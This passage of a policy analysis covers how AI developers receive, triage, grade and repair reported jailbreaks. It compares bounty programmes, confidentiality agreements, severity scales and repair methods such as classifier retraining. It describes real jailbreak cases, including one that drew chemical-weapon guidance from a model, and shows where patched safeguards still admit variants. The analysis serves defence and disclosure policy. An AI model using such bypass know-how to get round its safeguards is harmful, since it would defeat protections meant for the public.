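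Piao and colleagues report that companies accepted jailbreaks 27% of the time, but that figure is based on only 11 mentions of jailbreaks across all the policies. Companies accepted jailbreak reports in three of those mentions and excluded them in eight. At most three of the 264 companies, or about 1%, therefore explicitly invited such reports. Companies were much more willing to accept AI flaws that resembled familiar software flaws, such as unauthorised access to data, which was in scope in all nine mentions of it.

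The researchers divided the companies into three groups by their approach to AI flaws.

| Approach | Companies | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 9 actively encouraged reports of AI flaws, 29 added AI to an existing policy, and 8 offered a separate channel without rewards |
| Silent | 115 | Accepted security reports under policies that did not mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | 96 had no channel at all, and 7 refused reports about AI |

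These labels are only a rough guide to how a company treats reports. Most of the "restrictive" companies had published nothing, and the researchers may have missed a few contact addresses. A "proactive" company may still refuse jailbreak reports. Piao and colleagues place Google and Meta among the most supportive companies, yet both exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. A company may also repair AI flaws that its policy doesn't mention, as Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has done.

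The sample also leaves out many small businesses that build products on other companies' models. The researchers' preliminary look at these businesses suggested that their policies did not yet address AI flaws, so the true share of companies with no reporting channel may be higher.

### Programmes at the leading developers

When Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared leading AI developers on 3 August 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. The table shows the main programmes.

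| Programme | Jailbreaks covered | Who can take part | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Cyber | Anyone | None | Allowed once the researcher has agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal, biological | Approved applicants | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| OpenAI's biological bounty | Biological | Approved applicants | Yes | A confidentiality agreement covers all findings |

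Anthropic announced the cyber programme when it returned Fable 5 to service. It runs the programme through HackerOne, a company that manages bounty and disclosure programmes. The terms in the table come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who consider the programme unusually transparent. Researchers can also report the same jailbreak to other affected developers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made this programme more open than its biological one because of outside pressure rather than a difference in risk. The US government had just forced the company to suspend Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak, so it needed to show that it handled such reports well. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but there are other possible reasons. Security researchers already expect to publish their findings, and a leaked biological jailbreak could do more lasting damage than one that helps people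 find software flaws.

They also describe Anthropic's closed bounty as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's page, dated March 2026, mentions only biological threats. A researcher with a universal jailbreak for nerve agents would therefore have to ask whether it qualifies.

Anthropic's May 2026 rules for its software bounty exclude jailbreaks from rewards but ask people to e-mail them with enough detail for the company to reproduce the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate their case when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to report such a jailbreak safely. But an e-mail address alone is far from a working intake process. The software rules give a different address from the older disclosure policy, and neither document explains how the company will protect dangerous material or when it will decide on a report.

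OpenAI also separates jailbreaks from software flaws when it assigns CVE identifiers, the reference numbers in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Security teams around the world use these numbers to check whether a flaw affects them. OpenAI can assign them for its own products, but it excludes jailbreaks and refers people to "dedicated channels". Removing that exclusion would probably change little, because OpenAI generally does not reserve numbers for flaws on its own servers, where its hosted models run. Outsiders therefore cannot use the catalogue to look up which jailbreaks OpenAI knows about or has repaired.

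In November 2026, OpenAI raised its rewards for reporting flaws in its software. Reports of the most serious flaws can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). In one of OpenAI's examples, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Neither outlet reports any change in rewards for jailbreaks.

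Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google instead relies on reporting tools inside its products. When the researchers tried these tools, they could mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal in their country. Google did not acknowledge the first kind of report and warned that it might not act on the second. Neither option let them describe a technique that works on hundreds of requests, because each covers only a single answer.

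SpaceXAI refers people to a safety e-mail address. In October 2025, when the company was still called xAI, Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several harmful answers, among them redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

The company may have repaired the problem without telling him, or no one may have read his message. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may also avoid acknowledging such reports because they fear lawsuits. If someone later used the jailbreak to hurt people, a written reply could help the victims' lawyers show that the company had known of the danger. Legal scholars raised this concern in 2024, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced xAI. Whatever the reason, Barton-Cooper could not tell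 whether the model was still giving out weapon instructions.

### The case against broad confidentiality agreements

Researchers who join a closed bounty get a proper channel for reporting jailbreaks but have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic lets participants reveal that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need permission to discuss any jailbreak, even one the company has already repaired. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

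Their first objection is that one technique often works on several companies' models. A participant who reports it to OpenAI may not be free to warn Google, because the agreement does not clearly allow it. Meanwhile, an attacker who finds it can use it on every model that remains vulnerable. Anthropic recognises this problem in its policy for ordinary software flaws, where it asks researchers to report separately to each affected company.

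Broad confidentiality agreements also hide how well developers respond. If a company took a year to fix a serious jailbreak, the person who reported it could not tell a government or the public about the delay. Customers would see the company's claims about its safeguards but not the failures found through its own bounty program.

The agreements may also drive away the people developers need most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many jailbreakers choose to publish on X instead of staying silent indefinitely. They also point to critical Hacker News comments about OpenAI's biological bounty for GPT-5.5, including one from someone who had relevant interests but thought the agreement was a lot to ask. A few comments cannot show how many skilled testers stay away, and the people who sign are not free to describe their experience.

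In ordinary software, researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure: they report a flaw privately and publish it after an agreed time. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws that it finds in other organisations' software 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic argues for the shorter deadline on the grounds that someone else is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. That argument also applies to jailbreaks, at least to those that automated attacks can find, but participants in Anthropic's closed bounty have no date after which they can discuss their findings publicly.

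Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the agreements but loosen them. Full prompts and harmful answers would stay secret, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period. They could also inform governments and other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in this, since they do the kind of testing that such agreements restrict. But their account of Anthropic's terms matches the company's own page, and the changes they ask for are modest.

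### The developers' reasons for restricting reports

The best reason for secrecy is that a jailbreak can give many people access to dangerous information at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, so the disagreement is about what researchers can reveal after a repair. Developers have a better argument here than the comparison with software suggests, because a retrained classifier, unlike a good software patch, may still miss close variants of the reported attack. Even a general description of a "resolved" jailbreak could therefore help an attacker find one that still works. This risk justifies vague descriptions and long delays for biological jailbreaks, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold a jailbreak from a government or from another developer whose model has the same weakness.

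Developers also worry about the number of reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC and AISI warned that sorting and managing them could be expensive. Recent experience with software supports the warning. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) describes a 22% rise in reports to HackerOne from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. AI tools help researchers find more real flaws, but also produce many invalid and duplicate reports. Clubic reported that the open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 because of the number of unreliable submissions, some of them generated by AI.

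Jailbreak reports may be even harder to sort. A jailbreak that works once may fail on the next nine attempts, and it may take a biologist to judge whether the model's answer is dangerous. Participants in Gray Swan's November competition broke models roughly 160,000 times, and a developer could not have experts read every result.

Suppose an open programme receives 400 reports a month, 20 of which describe real jailbreaks, and a reviewer spends 40 minutes on each report. Reviewing them takes about 267 hours a month, or more than 13 hours for every real jailbreak. An automatic filter that closed half of the reports would halve that time. But if it wrongly closed one in ten of the reports that describe real jailbreaks, the developer would miss two jailbreaks a month unless the reporters could appeal.

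Bounty platforms already have several ways to manage the volume of reports. HackerOne now requires researchers to verify their identity and uses AI to close obvious spam and duplicates, according to Ng. These changes probably make Anthropic's cyber programme slightly less open than it was in August. The developers of Firedancer, which is cryptocurrency software, make researchers give up one unit of the currency SOL for each report they want considered for a reward. Anthropic requires a working demonstration for its software bounty and may close theoretical reports written by AI. None of these measures requires researchers to stay silent, so the flood of weak reports justifies better filtering but not broad NDAs.

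Google objects that jailbreaks do not suit disclosure programmes at all. According to Piao and colleagues, it excludes them partly because they affect only the user's own session. That reasoning makes sense for ordinary software, where the typical victim is another user whose data an attacker steals. But a user who extracts instructions for a weapon wants the answer, and the possible victims are people who have never used the product.

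Google also argues that complete mitigation may be infeasible and that these problems need long-term work across several disciplines. OpenAI has similarly argued that developers cannot fix such flaws directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after training on a few examples. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 partly supports both sides, because it took only weeks but interfered with harmless requests.

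Even if Google is right about the repair, it could accept the reports. A developer that knows about a jailbreak can search its records for other people using it, close their accounts, or restrict a feature while it works on a better classifier. Piao and colleagues similarly recommend a dedicated address for safety problems, which they say lets a company track abuse without promising a technical fix.

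## Confirming a reported jailbreak and grading its severity

Once a report reaches the right team, the developer has to find out whether the jailbreak works and how much harm it could do. Security teams call this triage. It determines which findings engineers work on first and whether a finding justifies a repair that will also block harmless requests.

### Reproducing the result

The team first runs the reported prompts with the same model version, settings, tools and account type as the reporter used. A language model's output is partly random, so a single run proves little. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, ten attempts have a 35% chance of all failing (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and a reviewer who stopped there might wrongly close the report. It takes 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. An attacker can keep trying, so a technique with this success rate is still a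 serious finding if the answers are dangerous.

A reported jailbreak can fail to reproduce because the developer has changed a classifier since the researcher's test, or because the researcher left out part of the conversation. The team should ask about both before rejecting the report.

### Checking that the answers are correct and harmful

A model that has stopped refusing may still give a wrong answer. Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, as opposed to making a model say something toxic once.

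Staff can test a software exploit by running it against a copy of the target on an isolated machine. Nobody can safely test instructions for a pathogen that way, so a biologist has to judge the text. It helps to write down in advance what a usable answer would contain. In Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of over 1,000 adversarial prompts on subjects such as weapons and terrorism, a panel of language models marks the answers using a separate rubric for each prompt. Such panels can sort many answers quickly, but FAR.AI's automated judges missed nearly a quarter of the real jailbreaks in its leaderboard test. For the most dangerous subjects, people should therefore also check a sample of the answers that the panel marks as harmless.

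### Measuring breadth

The team then tries the technique on requests the researcher did not test. For a cyber jailbreak, these might involve the same kind of flaw in another program, a different kind of flaw, or a later stage of an attack, such as writing an exploit.

Small samples can mislead too. If the technique works on 15 of 20 requests, the true success rate on similar requests could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%, so the team could not yet tell whether the technique passes FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak.

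A jailbreak that works in a single exchange may not work in a long conversation or in a task where the model uses tools for hours. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute had a jailbreak of Fable 5 working in single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. A team that tested only the early version would have underestimated the jailbreak's severity.

### Comparing the model with weaker ones

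To measure uplift, the team gives the same task to weaker models that anyone can use, and to ordinary tools such as vulnerability scanners. Testers can easily make this comparison unfair by pointing a weaker model to the file where a strong model has already found a flaw, since examining one file is much easier than searching the whole program. Every model should get the same material, instructions and number of attempts, and the team should count false alarms as well as correct answers.

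The most persuasive comparison is with an open-weight model, because no company can withdraw or repair the copies people already hold, whereas a hosted model might later stop giving the same help.

### Looking for use in the wild

The developer also searches its stored conversations for the reported prompts and close variants, and looks for the technique on public forums. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. Because Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for only 30 days, a search for past use should begin when the report arrives, before anyone knows whether it is valid. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that nobody has used the technique, since an attacker may have worded the prompts differently or used them before the oldest stored conversation.

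Evidence of an attack can justify acting before a full repair is ready. Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. In June 2026, the company was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

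The team then has to describe its findings in terms that managers, other companies and governments can understand. For ordinary software flaws, security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. The industry had no accepted equivalent for jailbreaks when Anthropic published a draft of one in July 2026. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the draft as explicitly modelled on CVSS.

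Anthropic calls its draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels, from CJS-0 for findings that are merely informational to CJS-4 for critical ones, with low, medium and high in between. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up such experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
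- **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to produce a working attack, for someone who already knows the technique.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

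Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to break into computers, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker must be at prompting language models. A one-line prompt that helps only beginners would score low for capability gain and high for ease of weaponization.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the grader adds up the four scores and converts the total to a level. The developer can raise this level but not lower it. It might raise the level if a single answer is dangerous in itself, such as one that reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, since the jailbreak could otherwise get too low a grade for having worked only once. It might also do so if no repair will be available soon or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with other open findings.

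Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows that a jailbreak's severity grade depends on when it is assigned. The jailbroken model does the same thing in December 2021 and today, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain falls to zero and the severity level falls with it. Log4Shell's own CVSS score is still 10 out of 10 because it rates the flaw regardless of how many tools can find it.

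Discoverability can also change suddenly, so a developer that scores a confidential technique 0 has to grade it again if someone publishes it. Even while the report is confidential, a low score may be too optimistic because other people can find the same technique. Anthropic uses this argument to defend shorter publication deadlines for software flaws.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026 so that different companies could grade jailbreaks the same way. The Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

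The framework has four scores, each from 0 to 3.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | The jailbroken model can attack about as well as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and nobody can adapt it | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation without a redesign |
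| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can get an automated result with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending on model use, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The grader adds the scores to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain also limits how high or low the rating can go. A jailbreak that gives attackers almost nothing new cannot get a high rating just because it is famous and easy to use, and one that gives them a great deal cannot get a very low rating just because it is hard to find.

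Tom's Hardware gives the example of using a jailbroken model to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Attackers can already buy such attacks on the black market, so the capability gain is zero unless the model's attack is better than those on sale.

The Forum says that companies should still handle a jailbreak that scores zero, using their usage policies and ordinary security ratings. A jailbreak that offers skilled hackers nothing new could still expose a company's customer data if the company has connected the model to its own records. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft holds that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone.

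The Forum's top score for capability gain is less demanding than Anthropic's in one respect. Anthropic compares the output with the work of human experts, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with one that has no safeguards. A fully jailbroken model of middling ability might therefore get the Forum's top score without matching an expert, if it did something existing tools could not.

### How the CNAS axes differ

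CNAS published its proposal, written for the US government, on 26 June, before either of these scales came out. CNAS wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency to reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test it on other companies' models and judge its severity.

| Aspect | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
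|---|---|---|---|
| Help beyond existing tools | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| Skill and effort to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Partly diffusion |
| Ease of obtaining | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Length and complexity of the task | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |
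| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical | No total score |

CNAS's depth axis has three levels: a single exchange, a conversation, and a long task that the model carries out with tools. The axis is a useful addition because serious cyberattacks often involve such tasks. CNAS's universality axis also covers jailbreaks that work in several fields, such as hacking and biology, whereas the other two scales cover only cyber misuse.

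For diffusion, CNAS distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing the exact prompt. A published prompt lets anyone copy the attack, while a description of the technique may help only skilled groups. CNAS does not add its axes together. This avoids implying that a point of depth is worth the same as a point of diffusion, but without a total, two officials could recommend very different responses to the same evidence.

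### Grading the technique from Amazon

Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models matched both results. Anthropic tried eight models on the exploit, including five of its own older or smaller ones, and all eight succeeded.

The scores below are an illustration based on the public evidence, not official grades.

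| Aspect | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum 1.0 | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help beyond existing tools | 0 | 0 | Capabilities already available |
| Range of requests | Above 0, because it found several vulnerabilities | 1 | Several prompts in one field |
| Skill and effort to use | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ease of obtaining | Low | 1 | A few skilled teams |
| Length and complexity of the task | Not scored | Not scored | Unknown |
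| Result | CJS-0 | Lowest rating | Low severity |

On both numerical scales, the zero for capability gain determines the result, so the other scores matter only if that zero is wrong. The scores for ease of obtaining are also uncertain. US officials had heard that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, according to CNAS. If those researchers found the same technique independently, it was easier to discover than one confidential report would suggest.

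If someone tried the technique on the Firefox exploits, where the underlying model far outperformed Opus 4.8, and it worked, the capability gain might rise from 0 to 3 on either scale. The unknown scores would then start to count, so this one experiment could move the jailbreak from the bottom of the scale to near the top.

Anthropic was also grading its own product while government restrictions kept it off the market. It says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, which gave both a chance to object. It also reports that CAISI's researchers found Fable 5's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But they were judging the safeguards as a whole, and Anthropic cites no outside comparison of what this technique achieved on Fable 5 and on weaker models. The zero is the best reading of the published results, but an independent group should repeat the tests.

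### Whether Fable 5 was "jailbroken"

The public dispute in June 2026 was partly about what "jailbreak" meant. CNAS quotes Anthropic's early description of the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", supported only by "verbal evidence". The administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak. Anthropic was describing the technique's scope and the quality of the evidence, while the administration was vouching for the source. Both descriptions could be true, but they didn't establish how much the technique would help an attacker.

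Amazon's researchers jailbroke Fable 5 if a jailbreak is any prompt that gets past a safeguard. Anthropic accepts this, since it calls the technique a bypass and trained a classifier to block it. No public evidence shows that the researchers found a universal jailbreak, which is a narrower meaning of the term, and Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet discovered one for Fable 5.

The hardest case is a definition of a jailbreak that requires the model to do something harmful. Anthropic calls the finding a minor jailbreak because, in its view, the technique reached only the safety margin. For example, the cooking assistant is supposed to refuse dessert recipes, but it might also refuse glazed ham as a precaution. Someone who gets the ham recipe has bypassed the filter without getting a dessert recipe.

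The vulnerability finding fits this description fairly well. The exploit demonstration fits less well, because Anthropic lists exploit development in the high-risk category, which it intends to block. Anthropic would presumably reply that even its small Haiku model could write this exploit. That is a good argument that the exploit provided little uplift, but the safeguards still let through a kind of request that Anthropic intends to block.

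The claim that Fable 5 was jailbroken was true under the broadest definition of a jailbreak, unsupported under the strictest, and debatable under those in between. There was no agreed definition or severity scale when the US government restricted access to the model, and two weeks later CNAS described the severity as still contested.

### Whether developers can grade themselves fairly

A low grade lets a developer delay a repair, avoid bad publicity and spare its customers extra false positives. Anthropic's rule that a level can go up but not down gives only limited protection against grading too low, because the developer also chooses the scores that produce the level. If the developer scores a jailbreak 0 instead of 1 for capability gain, the calculation ends there. The Forum's members have the same conflict of interest, since the framework would apply to their own models.

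Google's response to FAR.AI shows why developers should publish the severity grades they give jailbreaks. After FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks in Gemini 3.1 Pro, Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of the model's safety because jailbreaks vary in severity. Jailbreaks do vary in severity, and FAR.AI had not checked whether the harmful answers were accurate. But without published grades, readers could not judge how much this mattered.

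Researchers can be biased in the other direction, because a severe finding brings more attention and sometimes more money. Developers could reduce both problems by publishing the score on each axis, with the success rates and comparison models used to set it. Another grader could then challenge one score instead of arguing about the overall label. For a biological jailbreak, developers could leave out the prompts and answers. Grading by government agencies, as CNAS proposes, would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but officials might favor high grades because the public would blame them more for an attack than for blocked legitimate work.

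### Whether a moving baseline excuses weak safeguards

Both numerical scales give a jailbreak less weight when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. This is reasonable for a single incident, but it can give every developer an excuse not to repair its model. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models and someone finds a jailbreak for each. Each company can cite the other's model, score its own jailbreak at zero and decide not to repair it, which leaves the dangerous help available from both.

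This could easily happen, because safeguards differ so much between companies. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI warned that an attacker refused by one model can move to the next. If the baseline included everything a $58 jailbreak can extract from Grok 4.5, other developers' failures would look less serious because of one competitor's weak defences.

A stricter baseline would count ordinary tools and help from models that haven't been jailbroken, but not help from a competitor's jailbroken model. It would still need to include jailbroken open-weight models, since attackers can keep using those whatever any company does. Anthropic's baseline includes scanners, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources", so it is unclear whether a competitor's jailbroken model counts. The Forum's baseline appears looser, since Tom's Hardware says it covers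 black-market services and models with fewer safeguards.

The baseline can also fall if a competitor repairs or withdraws its model, so a jailbreak that scored zero in July may offer real uplift in December. Developers should record the date and the comparison tools with each grade, and regrade unrepaired jailbreaks when those tools change. They could also record separately whether the attack was already publicly known, because a jailbreak that adds no capability can still show that the developer failed to block a familiar technique.

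### Jailbreaks outside cybersecurity

Neither numerical scale covers biological or chemical weapons, and changing the examples would not be enough to extend them. A lenient baseline makes more sense for software because defenders also benefit from finding flaws. Anthropic deliberately lets Fable 5 find vulnerabilities that many other models can find, so that people can fix them. There is no comparable fix for a new pathogen. Graders also cannot safely test answers about these weapons, so a score of zero for biological uplift would depend much more on expert judgement.

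Other public measures fill only part of this gap. Gray Swan's published break rates for chemical and biological safeguards measure how reliably a safeguard holds, but not whether a successful attempt produced a textbook fact or a missing step in making a weapon.

0DIN, an AI security group, has a scale called the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF), which does cover these subjects. According to Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, its seven scoring attributes cover harms that include chemical and biological threats, illicit drugs and copyright violations. Each scoring module measures how much prohibited content the model produces, on a scale from 0 to 100. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* combines this with the technique's reach to give a score from 0 to 10:

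JEF = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*)

Here *V* is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique breaks, *M* is the share of tested models it breaks, *R* is the share of subjects people can adapt it to, and *F* is the average content score as a fraction. In 0DIN's example, a technique scores 6.95 when it breaks models from three of five vendors and seven of ten models overall, works on two of three subjects, and has an average content score of 80%.

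Now suppose another technique works on only one of the ten models, and so for only one of the five vendors. Nobody can adapt it to other subjects, but it extracts complete instructions for a biological weapon. Its score is 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0 + 0.3) = 3.65. A technique that extracts most of the text of copyrighted books from several companies' models could score nearly twice as much. JEF can help show how widely a technique works, and so which other companies have the same problem, but it has no term for how much harm the content could do.

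CNAS's axes are a better starting point for biology because they apply to any subject and account for how dangerous the content is. A developer using them would still need biologists to decide what counts as a severe unlock, preferably before the first report arrives. Those judgements will be uncertain and the possible harm is very large, so a biological jailbreak should not get the lowest grade just because weaker models gave similar answers in a quick test.

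## Choosing and building a repair

After grading a jailbreak, a developer needs to find out which part of the system failed before deciding what to change. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a test of Anthropic's safeguards in which one report appeared to show a universal jailbreak. The cause was a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after a classifier had flagged the answer. Retraining the classifier would not have helped, because it had already caught the harmful answer.

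### The available repairs

Developers publish few measurements of most of these repairs, so many entries in the table are estimates.

| Repair | Speed | What it stops | Harmless use it affects | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending accounts | Minutes to hours | One user, until they open another account | Little, if staff check the evidence | Staff time |
| Changing the system prompt | Hours | Some variants, unreliably | Some | Slightly longer prompts |
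| Blocking known text | Hours | Copies and near copies | Little, if the pattern is specific | Almost none |
| Retraining a classifier | Days to weeks | The technique and many variants | Depends on the examples and threshold | None beyond the existing classifier |
| Retraining the model's refusals | Weeks or longer | Possibly the whole technique | Can spread to unrelated requests | None per request |
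| Sending blocked requests to a weaker model | Immediate, if already built | Nothing the classifier misses | Users get a weaker answer | Usually small |
| Restricting access | Hours to switch off a feature, longer to verify users | Misuse by people without approval | All use by people without approval | Identity checks |
| Withdrawing the model | Hours | All misuse of the hosted model | All of it | Lost revenue |

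Suspending an account stops one person but leaves the jailbreak working for everyone else. Anthropic's research summary *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) suggests investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. This probably helps most against automated attacks that send many flagged requests before one succeeds. Security testers and toxicologists also set off classifiers, so staff should read some of a user's conversations before closing the account.

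*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of reacting to a new jailbreak, including the two cheapest technical repairs: matching prompts against text patterns and retraining a classifier. A language model wrote the patterns to match the known attack prompts. With a single example of each attack, the patterns cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 15-fold, but they worked much less well on altered versions than the retrained classifier did.

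Another method added a short reminder of the model's principles to the user's prompt, which is close to changing the system prompt. When the researchers had only the original examples, this worked better than both the text patterns and the retrained classifier. With more examples, it barely improved, and the classifier did better. A developer could therefore use added instructions on the first day while it collects more examples to retrain a classifier.

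Retraining the model to refuse is slower because it can affect every answer the model gives, so the developer has far more to test. It may also achieve less than adding a classifier. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break Anthropic's safeguards. A model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and one with ordinary refusal training to about 14%. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

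That comparison does not show what would have happened if Anthropic had retrained the model on those particular attacks. OpenAI's repair of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's tests suggests that targeted retraining can work, but OpenAI made that change before release, when no customers depended on the model's behaviour.

Sending blocked requests to a weaker model makes false positives less disruptive, but it does not detect more attacks, and the attacker can then try to jailbreak the weaker model.

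Restricting access works best when the developer can tell professionals from everyone else. Anthropic now gives approved biologists models with more permissive biology safeguards through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Building such a programme takes time, so in an emergency a developer may have to switch the feature off for everyone. Withdrawing the model is the least targeted option. Programmers and writers lost access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026 because of a technique that concerned software vulnerabilities.

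CNAS recommends that the US government match its response to the severity of the jailbreak. The responses range from a patch, to a broader correction of the safeguards and identity checks, to cutting off public access. CNAS adds that governments can protect the likely targets, for example by helping to secure systems that attackers could now break into. Protecting targets may be the only useful response to a jailbreak of an open-weight model.

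### When a temporary measure should come first

A developer can often reduce the harm within hours, while a lasting repair takes days or weeks. Let *h* be the expected harm per day while the jailbreak works, *r* the fraction of it that a temporary measure would prevent, *c* the measure's daily cost to harmless users, and *K* the one-off cost of setting it up. If the lasting repair is *T* days away, the temporary measure is worthwhile when

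(*rh* − *c*)*T* > *K*.

Suppose a jailbreak causes $50,000 of expected harm a day. A temporary block would prevent 60% of that, cost harmless users $10,000 a day and take $100,000 of staff time to set up. It would save a net $20,000 a day, so it pays for itself if the lasting repair is more than five days away. If the lasting repair is a new classifier that will be ready tomorrow, the staff should finish it instead of setting up the block.

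The severity grade affects *h*. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools can usually wait for the next planned classifier update. If someone publicly posts a serious technique, *h* rises at once. A developer might then block the published text that afternoon, suspend the accounts already using it, and retrain the classifier over the following week.

The calculation is less useful when one answer could contribute to a catastrophe, because a small error in the estimated probability could change the result completely. Peng and colleagues say that fast repair suits cases where each failure does little damage and an attacker needs to use the jailbroken model for a long time, but that it is inadequate on its own where a single answer could cause great harm. In those cases, the developer should restrict the dangerous capability until the repair is ready, even if this inconveniences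 many people.

Temporary measures also tend to last. Even after Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's temporary block on biology, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their work. When a developer introduces a temporary block, it should decide what evidence would justify removing it.

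### Rapid response from a few examples

In 2024, defenders had a poor record of building safeguards in advance. Peng and colleagues noted that attackers had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release. They proposed that developers should instead watch for new jailbreaks and repair them quickly, an approach they called rapid response. Their most successful method had four steps:

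1. **Collect examples.** The developer finds one or more prompts that have worked. The researchers used six published types of attack and tested how well each repair worked after the developer had seen only a few successful prompts of each type.
2. **Generate variants.** A language model summarises the strategy behind an example, then writes new prompts that use the same strategy for other harmful requests. The researchers had it make 1,000 attempts per type of attack.
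3. **Retrain the input classifier.** The training set contained 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts. The researchers went through it once and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which is much cheaper than retraining a whole model.
4. **Reset the threshold.** After training, they adjusted the classifier's threshold so that the system would refuse the same share of requests in the training data as before.

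The researchers then tested the repair on new harmful requests, using both the attacks it was trained on and altered versions of them. Across three language models, training on one example of each attack cut the success rate more than 240-fold for the original attacks and more than 15-fold for the altered versions. If an attack had worked half the time, it would now work at most about 0.2% of the time in its original form and 3.3% in an altered one. The repair was therefore very effective against known attacks, but a patient attacker with an altered version could still succeed.

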